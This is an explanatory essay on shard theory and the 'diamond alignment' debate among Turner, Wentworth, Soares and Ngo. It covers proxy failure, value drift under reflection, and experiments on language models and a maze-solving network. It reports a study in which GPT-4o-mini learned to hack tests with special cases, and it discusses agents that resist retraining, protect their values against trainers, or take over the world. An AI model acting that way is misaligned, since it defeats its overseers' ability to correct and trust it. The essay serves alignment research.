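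He thought human values supported the idea. He described a person's decisions as guided by thousands of small shards, and thought that removing one would not ruin the rest. He didn't expect someone who likes coffee and someone who doesn't to become bitter enemies if they thought about their values for long enough.

Wentworth replied that this has nothing to do with shards, because people who like coffee just want to drink some, not fill the universe with it, so they have little to fight about. Turner then imagined someone who shares all of another person's values but objects to anyone drinking coffee. This person would be a nuisance to coffee drinkers, but Turner didn't think the person would kill over it, and their other values might well overrule the objection.

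Wentworth also denied that human values would still lead to a good outcome if one part were missing. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that removing boredom alone would lead to a dystopia, because beings without it might repeat one favourite experience forever.

The effect of losing a shard depends on what that shard did. An agent that makes diamonds could lose its fondness for sparkle without much effect. But if it lost the only shard that distinguishes diamonds from good fakes, it might make no diamonds, even with hundreds of other shards intact.

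This sort of toughness isn't special to shards either. A commenter on one of Turner's later essays described a scoring system that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and takes a weighted average of their grades. Removing a few of the patterns probably wouldn't harm it. On this view, having a large number of patterns protects the agent.

### Proxies that fail together

Wentworth's main objection to the ensemble was that its shards are likely to fail under the same conditions. If every shard is an imperfect proxy, some actions would probably satisfy all of them and still produce nothing the trainers wanted.

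Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent has ten shards, each with a 20% chance of tracking real diamonds. If the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the trainers' stones include fakes that mislead every shard in the same way, and that otherwise each shard has a 40% chance of tracking real diamonds. Each shard still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to just under 50%, and adding a thousand more shards can't raise it above 50%.

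Pope's ensemble forms in one network from one set of rewards, so its members are unlikely to be independent. Twenty undetected fakes strengthen every shard that responds to appearance. The trainers could make the shards less alike, for example by having the robot identify some stones by touch and others by hardness or heat conduction, since a fake that looks real may fail those tests. Turner's text adventures could also help, because nothing in them has an appearance.

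Having one good shard may still not be enough. Suppose shards that value only real diamonds have 30% of the influence in an agent, and the other shards value fakes just as much as real ones. The agent can make ten fakes with the resources needed for one diamond. If it chooses the plan with the highest total value across its shards, weighted by influence, the diamond scores 1 and the ten fakes score 7, so it makes only fakes. If its shards instead divide the resources in proportion to their influence, 30% goes into real diamonds.

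Turner's guess about proportional shares is closest to the second arrangement, and his argument depends heavily on it. Wentworth thought shards might bargain if each could veto a plan, because the shard that wanted real diamonds would block any plan that left it worse off. But he called this a very specific story that requires highly intelligent shards, and it still needs at least one shard that matches the target exactly. Turner didn't expect shards to have vetoes either.

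Wentworth added that without vetoes, a mixture of shards need not produce a mixture of behaviour. A group of similar shards with enough of the weight controls what the agent does. In the last example, the shards that accept fakes form such a group whenever the agent chooses the option with the highest total.

### Searching for plans

Wentworth describes actions that satisfy every proxy but produce nothing good. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when someone tries hard to maximise it. Turner thinks the law applies to some AI designs but much less to an agent made of shards. He developed this view in a series of essays in November and December 2022.

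The last of them, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticises a common way of dividing up alignment. Outer alignment means writing an objective that would have good results if an AI optimised it, and inner alignment means getting the AI to optimise that objective. Suppose the objective is the number of diamonds that an extremely smart person expects a plan to produce. Turner argues that an agent devoted to this objective cares only about getting a high estimate from the person, not about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate, such as one written to deceive them. The objective would have to be robust to every such plan, and Turner considers this extremely hard, unnatural and unnecessary.

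Turner thinks an agent with a diamond shard is different because the shard helps decide which plans the agent considers. In an example he gave Wentworth, the agent's diamond concept is flawed and becomes extremely active for plans that lead to certain diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. If the agent examined such a plan closely, the flaw would make it favour the plan. But the agent understands itself well enough to predict this, and it can also predict that the plan would produce no diamonds, so it has no reason to work the plan out.

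He made a similar point with a man who is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he abuses his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he can stay away from the house and try to get rid of the problem. His good values can fail in some situations as long as they lead him to avoid those situations. Turner admitted that he had no general rule for which highly rated plans an agent should refuse to examine, though he thought researchers could find one.

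In a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner grants that agents may fool themselves a little by accident because of the optimizer's curse, which is that picking the option with the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. Turner says he rarely considers more than three plans at a time, because his habits of thought do most of the narrowing down before he compares any.

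A more capable agent may consider far more plans. If one plan in a million would fool it completely, an agent that examines three plans at random has a three-in-a-million chance of meeting such a plan, while one that examines a million has a 63% chance. Turner would object that his agent doesn't search at random, because it avoids the kinds of plans where it expects trouble. This works for traps that the agent can recognise before it examines a plan closely. It can recognise the bacteria trap because it already knows about the flaw in its concept, but it can't deliberately avoid plans that exploit a flaw it has never noticed.

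The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this differs from simply thinking for longer. He imagined a man who wants to help people with his donations and considers thinking much harder about how to do it. The man predicts that he would waste his life on philosophy, or be persuaded by some far-fetched argument about the distant future not to help anyone now. Because he wants to help people, he decides not to think any further. The same reasoning stops Turner's agent from looking for ways to fool itself, but here it might stop the man from learning that his present plans do little good. Kokotajlo suspected that the two cases lie on a spectrum. Turner replied that people do sometimes fall for plans that only seem to serve their values, but that intelligent people generally want to avoid this. Kokotajlo still wanted to know what makes a plan's appeal misleading.

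Another commenter pointed out that people often fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies, even though they don't search through every possible plan. Turner answered that in most such cases someone else has worked hard to deceive the victim. The commenter replied that many strange religions and philosophies come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted this as some evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had believed. The commenter then argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search as much as that society does, and would encounter such thoughts at least as often.

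The same discussion included the worry that if someone else builds an AI that does search for the highest-scoring plan, it may outcompete a more cautious one. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because such an AI would have to put much of its effort into protecting its scoring rule from the plans it was searching through.

Even if Turner is right about all this, steering protects only the values the agent already has. A commenter gave the example of "liemonds", a made-up substance that the agent's values don't distinguish from diamonds. An agent that fills the universe with liemonds is getting exactly what it wants, not fooling itself, and the commenter asked how it could be expected to know that liemonds didn't count. The commenter saw getting the agent to choose diamonds over liemonds as the core of the alignment problem.

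Turner made a related concession to Wentworth, agreeing that trainers may need considerable skill to give good rewards in the situations the agent actually meets. He hoped to avoid the much larger task of grading every situation an AI could imagine. An undetected fake on the laboratory table is a problem with the first task.

### Correct rewards for the wrong reasons

In his argument with Wentworth, Turner questioned whether "perfect labelling" was the right goal. Trainers who reward the robot exactly when it approaches a real diamond apply their rule without error. But Turner used "perfect" to mean rewards that make the agent care about diamonds, and he didn't want to assume that error-free rewards would do that. He later suggested that error-free labels might still produce bad behaviour, and in 2025 two researchers he mentored tested this on a language model.

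The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini small programming problems, each with a few tests in the prompt, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass such a test only by cheating, for instance by adding a special case that returns 20 for those three numbers. The researchers counted any answer with such a special case as a hack.

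The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if it had to write special cases. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. Another language model judged whether each answer was a hack, and one of the researchers checked many of them by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and its honest final program.
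3. They trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce these examples. In one version, the prompt still contained the encouragement to hack. In the other, they removed it, so the model learned to give the same reasoning and the same program in response to an innocent prompt.
4. They measured how often the trained models hacked on new problems of the same kind, both with and without the encouragement.

The model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest programs. The model trained with the innocent prompt hacked significantly more, even though every final program it learned from was honest.

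The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, partly to test whether the result arose only because a model can absorb traits from data written by a copy of itself, even when the data seem unrelated to those traits. Training with the innocent prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But every model hacked more after training with the innocent prompt than after training with the original prompt, so absorption from a copy can't be the whole explanation.

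The model's reasoning is the most likely cause. Under the encouraging prompt, the model often thought about the tests and then decided to be honest. In the example with three numbers, it noted that the expected answer was wrong and considered a workaround, but then wrote a correct function. Training on this example teaches the model to write the honest function, but also to think about workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

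Some readers thought this made the result less surprising. One said that the extra hacking was only slightly unexpected if most of the reasoning looked suspicious, and asked to see a random sample. The researchers then drew ten examples, of which two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. In the full set, 50% of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trained on the programs without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test.

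The researchers reported that training on honest programs with the innocent prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. Another reader objected that the ordinary training kept the encouraging prompt, so it may mostly have taught the model to hack when told to. The fairer comparison is between models trained on honest programs with and without the encouragement, and the effect appears there too.

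Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader separated this view into two claims. Training clearly makes written reasoning more likely when it is part of the training example. It is less clear that training strengthens the internal process that first produced the text, because the update favours the easiest way to produce the same words, and that may be a different process. Turner made much the same point in his November 2022 correction. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning more strongly than the one about internal processes.

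The experiment also differs from the diamond story in that the model learned by copying selected examples, rather than from rewards through a policy-gradient method. The researchers found the effect in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They said their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

Even so, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that judging outcomes correctly is enough. Turner's trainers could identify every stone correctly and still reward a robot that went to a diamond because it reasoned, "the trainer wants me to go to the object on the table". To avoid strengthening that reasoning, they would have to know why the robot went to the diamond.

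A language model's written reasoning gives its trainers some of this information, and the researchers considered penalising any suspicious intentions that appeared in it. They noted that the field regards this as a forbidden technique. A model penalised for writing down its intentions may learn to stop doing so, and its trainers would then lose this evidence.

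## Whether the value survives further training and reflection

Suppose the trainers avoid all these mistakes, and the robot goes to diamonds because it wants them. Most of its training is still to come, and later it will be able to examine and rewrite itself. Turner and Soares disagree about whether its desire for diamonds would survive both.

### The preservation argument

Turner's argument in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which he repeated in his reply to Soares, runs as follows:

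1. The agent chooses between plans mainly by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. It can foresee how a training update, or a change it makes to itself, would alter its values.
3. It expects that it would make fewer diamonds if it cared less about them.
4. It is able to prevent such a change.
5. It therefore prevents changes that would make it care less about diamonds.

This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things, including keeping their current goals. Turner doesn't state step 4 as a premise, but his agent keeps backups and sets tripwires, and it can also override training updates and limit how active each shard becomes. He applied the same reasoning to the values handshake, where the agent would reject a final set of values because they would produce no diamonds. Turner called this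 case "pretty strong", but wanted much more work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

The argument is not specific to diamonds, so an agent that mainly wants shiny things has the same reason to keep wanting shiny things. If the argument is sound, early mistakes will last as well as early successes.

The agent also won't necessarily refuse every risk to its values. An upgrade might double its output but have a 40% chance of making it stop caring about diamonds. If the agent expects to make a million diamonds without the upgrade, it can expect 1.2 million with it, so it accepts. Accepting three such upgrades raises the expected total to about 1.7 million, but leaves only a 22% chance that the agent still cares about diamonds. Turner's lotteries train the agent to take this kind of gamble. He would probably answer that an agent without rivals can wait for a safer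 upgrade, which is one reason his agent takes over the world before improving itself much further.

### When the agent begins to reflect

The argument applies only once the agent understands how its values change. In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, Steiner argued that this could happen too early, in which case the agent will lock in simple goals that the trainers don't want, or too late, when it has already begun to exploit situations where the reward is high for reasons the trainers never intended.

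In the diamond story, an agent that began to reflect before the trainers had shown it a sapphire might want to keep its liking for gems. It could then avoid the sapphire just to stop the trainers from changing it. An agent that began to reflect after years of training might already have come to want fakes that the trainers always reward, and it would then protect that value.

Steiner uses "lock-in" to mean whatever stops an agent from sliding into maximising its reward exactly as the trainers wrote it. People do something similar when they avoid heroin because they know how strongly it would stimulate the brain's reward system. Steiner asks how trainers would know when they want lock-in to happen, and how they could control it.

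In Turner's set-up, the trainers can hasten the agent's reflection more easily than they can delay it, because the agent learns about itself anyway as it learns to predict what it will see. Turner plans to form the diamond shard before the agent knows anything about training, which is impossible if the agent is a language model that has already read about training.

An agent can understand its training without yet being able to control it. In the discussion of the diamond story, one commenter expected that an agent would pick up patterns in its trainers' mistakes long before it could control which of its shards get reinforced, which would be a very advanced skill. If so, there is a long period in which the agent's values can go wrong before it can protect them.

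A supporter of shard theory doubted that reflection locks values in, because people reflect and pursue goals yet still change their moral views when they learn something new. Steiner didn't accept that future AI systems would handle the problem well just because people do. The supporter also thought experiments and theory could already improve understanding of reflection. Steiner replied that he would be surprised if any experiment could predict when an agent will start acting to preserve its goals. He thought researchers could begin to study how a curriculum shapes what an agent learns, but that reflection needed more abstract thought first and might require a different approach to alignment.

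### Better concepts that replace "diamond"

As the agent learns more, it will form concepts that people don't have, and some may predict reward better than "diamond" does. Turner relies on gradient starvation to hold such concepts back until the agent is smart enough to preserve its concept of diamonds deliberately.

Kokotajlo doubted that starvation would work and thought the agent's own wish to preserve the concept might be the only thing that stops it from adopting stranger and more effective ones. If so, nothing protects the concept until the agent begins to reflect, which makes late reflection even more dangerous.

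A reflective agent would also have to notice that a new concept differs from the old one. The two might classify 9,999 out of 10,000 stones the same way and differ only on one easily made substance, which the new concept counts as diamond. If an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible adopted the new concept, it would make mostly that substance. The agent would reject the new concept if it foresaw this, but it could only foresee it by comparing the two concepts on that substance.

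### Drifting despite knowing better

Turner admitted that an agent's values might drift even if it cares about diamonds and understands value drift. He described being about to open a web page and thinking that it would change his values in a way he didn't endorse. "Sometimes this thought works", he wrote, but sometimes it doesn't stop him.

The premise that the agent chooses actions by how many diamonds it expects them to produce has to hold whenever it could do something that changes its values. Shard theory itself gives a reason to expect lapses, since an agent made of shards may plan its week mainly around diamonds but still act mainly on its liking for games when a video game is nearby.

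Turner also noted that the agent may miss a change even if it tests each update on a copy of itself. For example, an update might leave its behaviour the same except that it stops pursuing diamonds whenever it sees something red. Turner called this example unrealistic but thought he could probably find a better one. If the flaw shows up in one scene out of 100,000 and the agent tests its copy on 10,000 random scenes, it has about a 10% chance of catching the flaw. Turner expected the agent to know about such failures and guard against them, especially if it can inspect its own workings instead of relying on tests of behaviour.

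### Loud values and quiet ones

Soares's objection would hold even without accidents like these. He argued that an agent's values after reflection depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts among its existing values. For example, most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people they can't see, or decide that they needn't care so much about the people in front of them.

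In another of Soares's examples, someone really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is more prominent than the unease, but that doesn't mean it will be what remains after reflection. Likewise, the diamond shard could be the most prominent one in the agent and still lose out to others. Soares saw no reason why an agent with many shards, some of which only promote good thinking, should settle on valuing diamonds.

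Turner agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways. But he thought a value's loudness is some evidence that it will survive reflection, because people are more likely to endorse things they enjoy and often do. He also thought one can understand why the enjoyment of mockery might lose. It directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness and empathy, which are active during reflection, whereas the enjoyment is active mainly during the mockery. He concluded that shards can disappear in particular ways, such as through direct conflict with more powerful shards, but he rejected the broader conclusion that any value might vanish for reasons nobody can understand.

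None of the other shards in Turner's agent opposes diamonds as such. A power-seeking shard or a staple shard only competes with the diamond shard for materials and energy, and Turner expects such competitors to trade. He suggested that some comets might be better for making diamonds and others for staples. Suppose there are ten comets of each kind, and each comet can yield 100 units of the product it suits or 10 of the other. The diamond and staple shards would get 550 units each if they split both kinds evenly, but 1,000 each if each took the kind that suits it. Turner added that things might turn out differently and that he still considered Soares's worry a live one.

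In Turner's reply, much depends on which shards are active during reflection. Another commenter on Soares's critique expected the result to depend mainly on the one or few shards most closely tied to the agent's reasoning, such as an interest in science or power. Such an agent might see its desire for diamonds the way a person sees their urge to eat ice cream whenever it's in front of them, as something to plan around but not one of their deepest values.

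Another commenter proposed training the agent on reflection too, by rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This might help connect the diamond shard with reflection. But the trainers would again be rewarding a conclusion without knowing what reasoning produced it, and an agent that wanted to protect some other value could give the same answer.

Commenters also discussed humans, whom evolution shaped to have offspring. One thought it obvious that many people would not stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they spend their resources on other things they value. The first accepted that many people might stop but thought a substantial number would continue, so a value could survive in part without special precautions. This argument relies on some people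 keeping the value when others lose it, so it doesn't show that a single AI would keep wanting diamonds.

### One inconsistency and three ways to remove it

To put numbers on Soares's bomb example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to helping a person who is present and 0.01 to helping someone far away. Helping either person means giving up a small convenience, which the agent values at 0.05. It therefore helps the person who is present but not the one far away.

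On reflection, the agent decides to give everyone the same weight. It could raise everyone to 1, lower everyone to 0.01, or average the two weights by how often it has used each. If 10% of its decisions concern people who are present, the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

| Weight given to each person | Helps someone present? | Helps someone distant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if present, 0.01 if distant (before reflection) | Yes | No |
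| 1 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| 0.109 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 for everyone | No | No |

With the weight of 0.01, the agent stops helping even the people in front of it. With the average weight, it makes the same choices here as with the weight of 1, but if helping cost 0.2, it would help someone only with the weight of 1. The average also depends on the agent's past. If only 3% of its decisions had concerned people who were present, the average would be just under 0.04, and the agent would help nobody even at the original cost.

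The diamond agent may have to resolve a similar inconsistency, because its trainers rewarded it for being near diamonds. If it cares a lot about diamonds within reach and very little about diamonds on a distant planet, it could come to want diamonds everywhere or lose most of its interest in them.

The preservation argument doesn't support any of the three uniform weights, because the agent, judging by its present weights, does best to keep them. Suppose it expects 100 more decisions, ten of them about people who are present. If it keeps its weights, it helps those ten people and gains 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. If it raises every weight to 1, it also helps 90 distant people at a loss of 0.04 each, and its total falls to 5.9. If it lowers every weight to 0.01, it helps nobody and gains nothing.

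### What coherence arguments imply

According to coherence arguments, inconsistent preferences can make an agent do worse by its own standards, so the agent has a reason to revise its values, and a capable agent will remove the inconsistency.

The agent with the two weights can do worse in this way because a distant person may be present tomorrow. Suppose it can prevent someone's accident today at a cost of 0.05, or wait until tomorrow, when the person will be in front of it and helping will cost 0.5. It has three options:

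- If it waits and then helps, today's weights give a total of 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, and tomorrow's give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- If it helps today, today's weights give −0.04 and tomorrow's give 0.95.
- If it commits itself now never to help, both give 0.

Waiting is worse than helping today under both sets of weights, so a coherent agent won't wait. But coherence doesn't determine whether the person gets help, because never helping ranks highest under today's weights and helping today ranks highest under tomorrow's. An agent that settles the matter today may therefore reach the opposite answer from one that settles it tomorrow.

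The best-known formal result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, also doesn't determine which outcomes an agent values highly. It shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then some utility function describes them. This function gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. If the function may cover whole histories of actions and observations, it can even describe an agent that twitches at random. Turner has argued that twitching is optimal for most utility functions of this very general kind.

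Turner accepts that a wide range of agents made of shards will end up maximising expected utility, though he considers this a fairly mild claim. In his example, an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, but its dog shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs while it works, so it ends up with fewer of both than it could have had. Both shards would do better if the agent stopped daydreaming, so it changes itself. This is the reasoning behind the values handshake, which Turner describes as a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some of the parties and harms none.

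The dog and diamond shards can stop interfering with each other in many different ways. Suppose they share ten units of material, the value of each product is the square root of the material spent on it, and the agent maximises

U = w · √x + (1 − w) · √(10 − x),

where x is the material that goes to diamonds and w is the weight of the diamond shard. The best choice of x is 5 when w is 0.5, 9 when w is 0.75 and 1 when w is 0.25. All three agents are perfectly coherent. To predict how many diamonds the agent will make, someone has to know what determines w, and coherence arguments don't provide that.

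Turner thinks an agent's existing values will determine whether a value survives further training and reflection. In his view, an agent makes a utility function to guide its own decisions. An agent with dog and diamond shards would therefore reject a proposed function if it could foresee that the function would fill the universe with tiny shapes that barely count as dogs or diamonds. Turner expects the final function to favor roughly what the agent already considers sensible, or at least nothing it can foresee to be bad.

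Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, agreed with that much but raised three problems. Individual shards may not be very intelligent, so they could choose a bad function by mistake. The function might suit the AI but not people. Competition might also force an AI to become a maximiser before it is ready. The first problem is the most direct one for the diamond story, because the shards can reject only the bad results they foresee.

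Dai also asked why the agent wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function for every situation, since that would guarantee that its shards never conflicted again. Turner had suggested that the agent wouldn't want to spend much computation on strange situations it never expects to meet. If he is right, its shards may still conflict in those situations.

### From reflexes to negotiators

A handshake requires shards that can predict what an agreement would lead to. A tendency to turn around near walls can't do that, and it is not obvious when a shard becomes able to. Kokotajlo objected that shard theory leaves out what happens between reflexes and negotiation, though he thought the theory improved on two older pictures of AI, a perfectly rational agent and a bag of simple rules. Researchers who used those pictures had never understood how a bag of rules turns into a rational agent. In his view,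 shard theory moves this problem inside the agent, where each shard has to make the same transition.

Turner said he was unsure in what ways shards resemble agents. He had been trying to write pseudocode, an informal program outline, for how an agent made of shards would plan and reflect, and one of his applicants had proposed a way to study how values negotiate. He later said that he had burned out before publishing more than the basics of the theory, and had turned to experiments because he had not yet confirmed that real networks form several shards for different situations. The behavioral selection model, a more recent attempt to predict what motivations training produces, does not cover reflection.

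The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought this gap contained the most interesting question, which was how simple rules combine into larger parts, and those into still larger ones, with each level pursuing goals more consistently than the one below. He complained that supporters of shard theory were so determined to refute the utility-maximiser picture that they ignored how a utility maximiser might arise from shards. Turner denied ignoring it and pointed to the diamond story and his exchange with Dai.

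The same uncertainty appears in the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* One participant thought the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, since they don't maximise anything and don't treat reward as their goal, but expected both to change by default with greater intelligence and more reflection. The person who started the discussion was unsure whether that would count against shard theory. A well-known list of the theory's main claims includes the prediction that the more agent-like shards will seize power. If they do, the theory may describe only an intermediate stage.

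### Value systematization

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way a collection of values might become simpler. An agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to see most of them as ways of increasing welfare.

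An agent that systematizes its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping its existing values and goals. It may change very little if it puts conservatism first, but if it cares a lot about simplicity, it may give up values that were once important to it. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and begins to lie whenever it is useful.

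Turner expects a value to disappear when it directly conflicts with stronger ones. In Ngo's example, honesty became a means to something else, and the person dropped it when it stopped being useful, without any such conflict being necessary. Ngo suggested that, in shard terms, negotiations among shards might produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. Turner's agent values diamonds, power and winning games, and could come to see all three as examples of "gaining control over things". It would then value diamonds only as long as making them was a good way to gain control.

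Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may go through training in which money is the only resource available. Wanting money then earns as much reward as wanting resources, and if the narrower value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. The two processes can work together. If an agent merges all but one of its values, the remaining one adds a lot of complexity, and the agent might drop it. A diamond shard that didn't fit with the merged values could disappear this way.

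A commenter objected that an agent that values three things for their own sake has no reason to start valuing a fourth thing that merely summarises them. At most, it would use the summary as a shortcut and check now and then that it was still getting the three things it wanted. For example, an agent that cares only about Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy because they would probably benefit, but it would reject a policy that helped the economy and hurt the two of them. The commenter thought that people drift towards broad values because they forget which of their values began as shortcuts, and that an ideal agent wouldn't forget.

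Ngo replied that broader concepts often change the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that living things fit their surroundings. The theory of evolution changed what they meant by fitness, because they realised that the old idea had never been well defined. Values can be equally vague. Someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for when they conflict, and no clear definition of lying. An agent can keep such values as they are and accept that they often won't determine what to do, or it can simplify them and accept that they may change a lot. Ngo thought highly capable minds would probably have ways of noticing and correcting thoughts that don't make sense.

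The preservation argument assumes that the agent can tell whether a change would make it care less about diamonds. But when Turner's agent discovers that it is a program running on many servers, its old desire to be near diamonds doesn't determine what counts as near, so it has no existing answer to preserve. The desire for more diamonds to exist has less of this problem, because it doesn't depend on where the agent is.

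Another commenter suggested that an agent could resolve a conflict between two rules by adding an exception. Skilled chess players do something like this as their sense of the game becomes more detailed and harder to put into words. Such an agent would become more consistent without replacing its values with simpler ones.

Ngo calls the idea very speculative. He expects early AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so need to simplify more. He therefore doubts that an AI would come to want something as remote from its training as a particular arrangement of molecules. But he warns that new circumstances might prompt an AI to systematize its values, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. An AI could then pass every test in training and systematize its values later,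 when it was in a position to take over.

### Experiments with language models

In experiments, some language models have acted to avoid retraining that would change their behaviour, so existing systems can do at least part of the reasoning in the preservation argument. A more direct test is to let a model revise itself and see which values it keeps.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to make itself better, for a total of 54 runs.

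Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values of all six models and persisted through repeated rewriting. In one run that Stroganov extended, GPT-4o wrote more than a hundred versions, and the core values remained while the wording kept changing. The models differed much more in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Grok-4 tended to finish when it was given no goal or the goal of becoming happier, but not when it was given the goal of improving.

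This is some evidence that stated values can survive a long series of revisions. But as Stroganov notes, the analysis covers the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models could also change only their prompts, so the trained network that wrote and judged each version stayed the same and could restore a value that had dropped out of the prompt. When Turner's agent changes its parameters, it also changes the network that will judge the next revision.

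*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports a less stable result. The experimenters gave coding agents different statements of values and measured how well each agent did on a programming benchmark as it improved itself. When the agents could also rewrite their values at every step, the differences between their scores were about a third as large. Compared with agents that had to keep their values, those that started with "openness", the most successful value, did worse, and those that started with "conservation", the least successful, did better.

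The agents evidently didn't protect their original values well enough for those values to keep affecting their work. This counts against a simple version of the preservation argument, in which an agent will protect any value it starts with. But Turner's argument concerns an agent that already decides mainly by one value, and a written statement may never have had that much influence over these agents. Their scores could also have converged while their values remained different.

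Some models may not have a settled value to preserve. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), researchers asked two models each question five times, with a setting that keeps random variation low. The models answered mathematical questions consistently but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions on a task that called for subjective judgement.

Inconsistent answers don't rule out a fairly strong preference, though. If a model prefers one of two answers 87% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that five tries will include both. An agent with a preference like that has something to preserve, but it would need many trials to tell whether a revision had changed the preference.

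## Tests on a maze-solving network

The diamond story describes an imagined training run. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues tested some of shard theory's claims on a real network, which steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They wrote down predictions as they went and invited others to do the same. This is the most direct test that supporters of the theory have made. The cheese corresponds to the diamond, and the top-right corner of the maze is the proxy.

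### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Turner's team tested a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that contains the yellow-gem experiment. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by combining information from neighbouring patches. It has no memory, but at every step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze. It then moves the mouse one square or leaves it where it is.

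The mouse starts at the bottom left. When it reaches the cheese, it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. Langosco and colleagues trained the network with PPO on 100,000 mazes, for 200 million steps in all, until it found the cheese nearly every time.

During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region, which makes up 4% of the largest mazes. At least two rules therefore earn full reward: going to the cheese wherever it is, or going to the top right and then to any cheese nearby. The rewards cannot separate these rules, for the same reasons as with diamonds and their proxies. But going to the corner square and stopping there would not earn full reward, because the cheese was usually elsewhere in the region, so the mouse had to learn to respond to cheese at least when it was close.

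Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks of this kind, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15. When the cheese was always in the corner square, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Turner's team chose the 5×5 network because its mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Forecasts from outside the team

Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer published a questionnaire after finishing their first experiments but before releasing the results. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, described the network and its training, and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. One question asked forecasters to divide 100% among three descriptions of the network:

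- It has a single objective and, in some reasonable sense, plans how to achieve it.
- It has several goals, each active in certain contexts.
- It is something stranger than either of these.

The second description is the one that shard theory suggests. Five people posted numbers, listed here under letters:

| Forecaster | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
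| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 0.5% | No number | 99% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Forecaster A had already talked to the team about the results and tried to answer as if that hadn't happened. Forecaster B wrote that the figure for contextual goals depended on the definition, which the questionnaire didn't give. A related question asked whether the team would conclude that the network combined one sub-policy for reaching the cheese with another for reaching the corner. B answered, "conclude what you want". As B noticed, the question asked people to predict the team's conclusion but let the team decide what counted as a correct answer.

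Other questions, listed in an appendix, were easier to check. For each of ten distances in the maze, such as the number of steps to the cheese, respondents were asked for the probability that it would affect the mouse's choice after accounting for the other nine.

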